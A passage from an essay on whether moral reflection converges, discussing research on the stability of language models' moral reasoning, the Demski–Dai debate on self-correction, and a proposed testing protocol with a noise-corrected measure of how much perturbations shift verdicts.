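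Even when final verdicts agree, the reasoning behind them may differ. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked models to reason about moral questions in four steps. Another model scored how much each step relied on each of five ethical frameworks, including ones based on duties, consequences and character. Depending on the model, the leading framework changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only about one run in six kept the same framework throughout. Runs with unstable reasoning were about 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion as runs with stable reasoning.

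This suggests that recording a model's reasons could help predict which of its verdicts will hold up. But the leading framework typically received only about 35 of 100 points, so a small difference in scoring could register as a switch. Switching between frameworks isn't necessarily a flaw, since a careful person would probably consider both duties and consequences before reaching a verdict. In a separate experiment with step-by-step reasoning, restricting models to a single framework lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%.

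### Could reflection correct its own errors?

The best reason to expect convergence is that people can notice their mistakes. An image classifier that mislabels a foggy picture can't flag its answer as odd and check it again. Demski's reply to Dai describes a system that looks for mistakes in its reasoning using its best current idea of what a mistake is. Demski suggests that if the system starts close enough to our position, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduces them. He also thinks it's harder to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about specific values.

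In a simple model of how this could work, a person removes 30% of her moral mistakes each year and makes three new ones, so that $m$ mistakes become $0.7m + 3$. Whether she starts with 100 mistakes or 20, the number approaches 10. After ten years she has about 12.5 in the first case and 10.3 in the second, so her starting point makes little difference by then.

However, two people with ten mistakes each may not have the same ten, so they could be equally good at moral reasoning and still disagree about many things. The result also depends heavily on the share of mistakes a person removes. One of Dai's examples of a distorted preference is a lack of interest in hearing arguments against one's own moral beliefs. If this lowers the share from 30% to 1%, the number of mistakes approaches 300 instead of 10. A small difference in how someone treats objections may then persist even if a small difference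 in what she believes disappears. This is one way the basin could be thick along some dimensions and thin along others.

Testers could also try changing how the reasoner responds to criticism, which this model suggests is one of the more dangerous changes. Hardly any of the experiments on moral verdicts did this. Most changed the wording, the order of the cases or what the reasoner knew about them.

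Asking philosophers to reflect didn't make their verdicts less dependent on order or wording, which is some evidence against strong self-correction. But a forced delay of 15 seconds is a poor substitute for years of thought, so this result is only weak evidence against Demski's suggestion.

Another commenter was optimistic because the distorted values in Dai's examples seem wrong in ways that people could check against reality. This is plausible for some of them. A person who supports a policy because she thinks it reduces poverty can find out that it doesn't. But if two people agree about all the effects of a policy and still disagree about how much liberty is worth giving up for them, it's less clear what they could check.

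A different commenter compared human values to cat classifiers. Countless functions fit any set of labeled cat pictures, yet training reliably finds one that also works on new pictures, because training methods favor simple functions. Reflection might similarly lead people toward simpler values as they remove contradictions. The comparison is good, but it supports only limited convergence, because two networks can both label ordinary pictures well and still label foggy ones very differently. Similarly, two people might come to agree about promises and theft while their principles diverge on cases neither has encountered, such as what we owe to digital minds.

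### What the changes have in common

Robustness might also carry over for the less ambitious reason that many changes affect reflection through the same features. Wording, emphasis and the order of arguments may all work mainly by changing which considerations a person notices first. If she then lists every consideration on both sides, the effects of all three should mostly disappear. Stability under a change of order would then be some evidence of stability under a change of emphasis, as the shared-features rule predicts.

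Stability under changes that affect what people notice gives us little reason to expect stability under changes that affect how much weight they give each consideration. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether to break a promise to their late father so that they can pay for a nephew's surgery. They may notice different things at first, but after a long conversation both know about the promise, the surgery and the money. If one simply cares more about promises, listing the considerations again won't bring them to agree.

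This distinction is a hypothesis, and the evidence from philosophers counts slightly against its optimistic half, because even people who considered both sides showed order effects. Researchers could test it by classifying each change in advance as affecting attention or weight, then checking whether stability carries over more often within each group than between them.

### Divergence that isn't a failure

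Some divergence is reasonable. Two people who have made different promises should reach different conclusions about what they ought to do, and two people with different evidence may disagree even though both are reasoning well. A test that counts these cases against convergence is too strict.

One reply to Dai suggests that reflection could lead to several endpoints that differ slightly but are all acceptable. This is reassuring only if the differences are small enough, and someone has to decide how small that is before looking at the results. We can probably ignore a difference over which holidays to celebrate, but if the endpoints differ about whether animals matter morally, billions of lives depend on which one we reach.

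People may also converge on what to avoid even if they don't converge on what's best. Four reflective people considering ten policies might all reject the same six but each have a different favorite. Yudkowsky suggests that ruling out a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering toward one. A finding that people converge on what they reject would help with ruling out futures, but in the example it would still leave four policies for someone who needed to know which is best.

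A failure to converge needn't mean that reflection has gone wrong, either. One commenter knows of no way to identify a person's "true values" except as the values she would reliably reach through the kind of reflection she would most endorse. On this view, if that reflection could lead her to either of two conflicting conclusions, her values were never fully settled, and there's no hidden fact about which conclusion reflects what she really values. Moral realists, who think that moral facts don't depend on anyone's reflection, would say instead that at least one of the conclusions is mistaken.

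The failures of image classifiers are also not direct evidence about people. People usually coped better than the 2018 networks with unfamiliar distortions, and they can ask others for advice, which classifiers can't do. The theorems and experiments rule out a general guarantee that stability carries over, but finding out how often it fails to do so in moral reflection would require experiments on moral reflection itself.

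### A better test

A convincing test would start with a fixed set of moral questions and a fixed procedure for reflecting on them. For a language model, the procedure could be twenty rounds in which the model reads a new objection and revises its view. The testers would record its verdict and reasons after every round, since a gap between runs that shrinks at first may grow later.

They would first measure the noise floor by running the same question many times without any change. Let $X$ and $X'$ be ratings from two unaltered runs, and let $Y$ and $Y'$ be ratings from two runs with the same alteration. Then

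$$G = \mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(X-X')^2] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y')^2]$$

equals the squared difference between the average ratings with and without the alteration. The two subtracted terms remove the random variation between runs.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the mean squared difference between altered and unaltered first verdicts is 9, and between repeated runs of either kind it is 5. Then $G = 9 - 2.5 - 2.5 = 4$, so the alteration shifts the average verdict by 2 points. If these figures are 6 and 5 after reflection, $G$ is 1, so reflection has halved the shift to 1 point.

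The noise also has to be small. If every run ends at a random point on the scale, the averages will match and $G$ will be close to zero, but reflection hasn't converged. This would be an example of what Yudkowsky calls spread. The measure can also miss alterations that leave the average unchanged but split the verdicts into two groups, so testers should also look at the full range of conclusions.

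Testers could also use $G$ to match the strength of alterations from different families. They could adjust each alteration until it has the same effect on first verdicts, say $G = 4$, then compare how much of this effect remains after reflection. A rewording and a change of narrator that each shift first verdicts by 2 points can be compared fairly, even if one looks much bigger. Some changes, such as the teacher's lesson about strangers, have little immediate effect and can't be matched this way. These need separate, longer tests, because their effects may appear only after many rounds.

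The families of perturbations should include changes to the reasoner as well as to the question. Testers could vary a model's initial position, the sources it trusts, how it responds to objections, and whether it usually gives up the principle or the intuition when they conflict. Changing these with a prompt only roughly imitates a different upbringing, but it comes much closer than changing an incidental detail of the question, such as the weather in a story.

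A second team should design a few more families of perturbations and keep them secret until the first team has finished its own tests. Before seeing any results for the new families, the first team would predict which ones will leave the conclusions unchanged and name the features behind each prediction. If the predictions are right, the testers have a reason to extend their findings to other families that affect the same features. If the model is stable under every family the first team used but fails on the new ones, the original result was probably too narrow.

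Testers also need to combine changes, because a reasoner may withstand each one alone but fail when they occur together. Six families give a manageable 15 pairs. Testers could apply each pair at half strength and compare the result with that of each change alone at full strength. They should also introduce some changes midway through the reflection, since people meet new arguments and new friends at all stages of life.

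Finally, some alterations should change the verdict. In a dilemma about whether a therapist should report a patient's threat, the patient in the control version might have been rehearsing lines from a play. A model that still recommends calling the police is stable for the wrong reason. People who don't see the results should sort the alterations beforehand into relevant, irrelevant and disputed. Testers can then report the disputed ones separately rather than deciding a moral question by how they count changed verdicts.

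A similar but much slower test is possible with people. One commenter on Dai's question proposed holding retreats for moral reflection, surveying the participants beforehand, and checking whether their initial views predict where they end up. This would use differences that people already have rather than invented ones. The organizers could also randomly assign participants to separate discussion groups, with different readings or the same readings in a different order. Since members of a group influence each other, 200 people in ten groups would provide only ten independent results. The study would also need a comparison group that completes both surveys without attending a retreat. People who give extreme answers on one survey tend to give less extreme answers on the next, which could easily look like convergence without this comparison.
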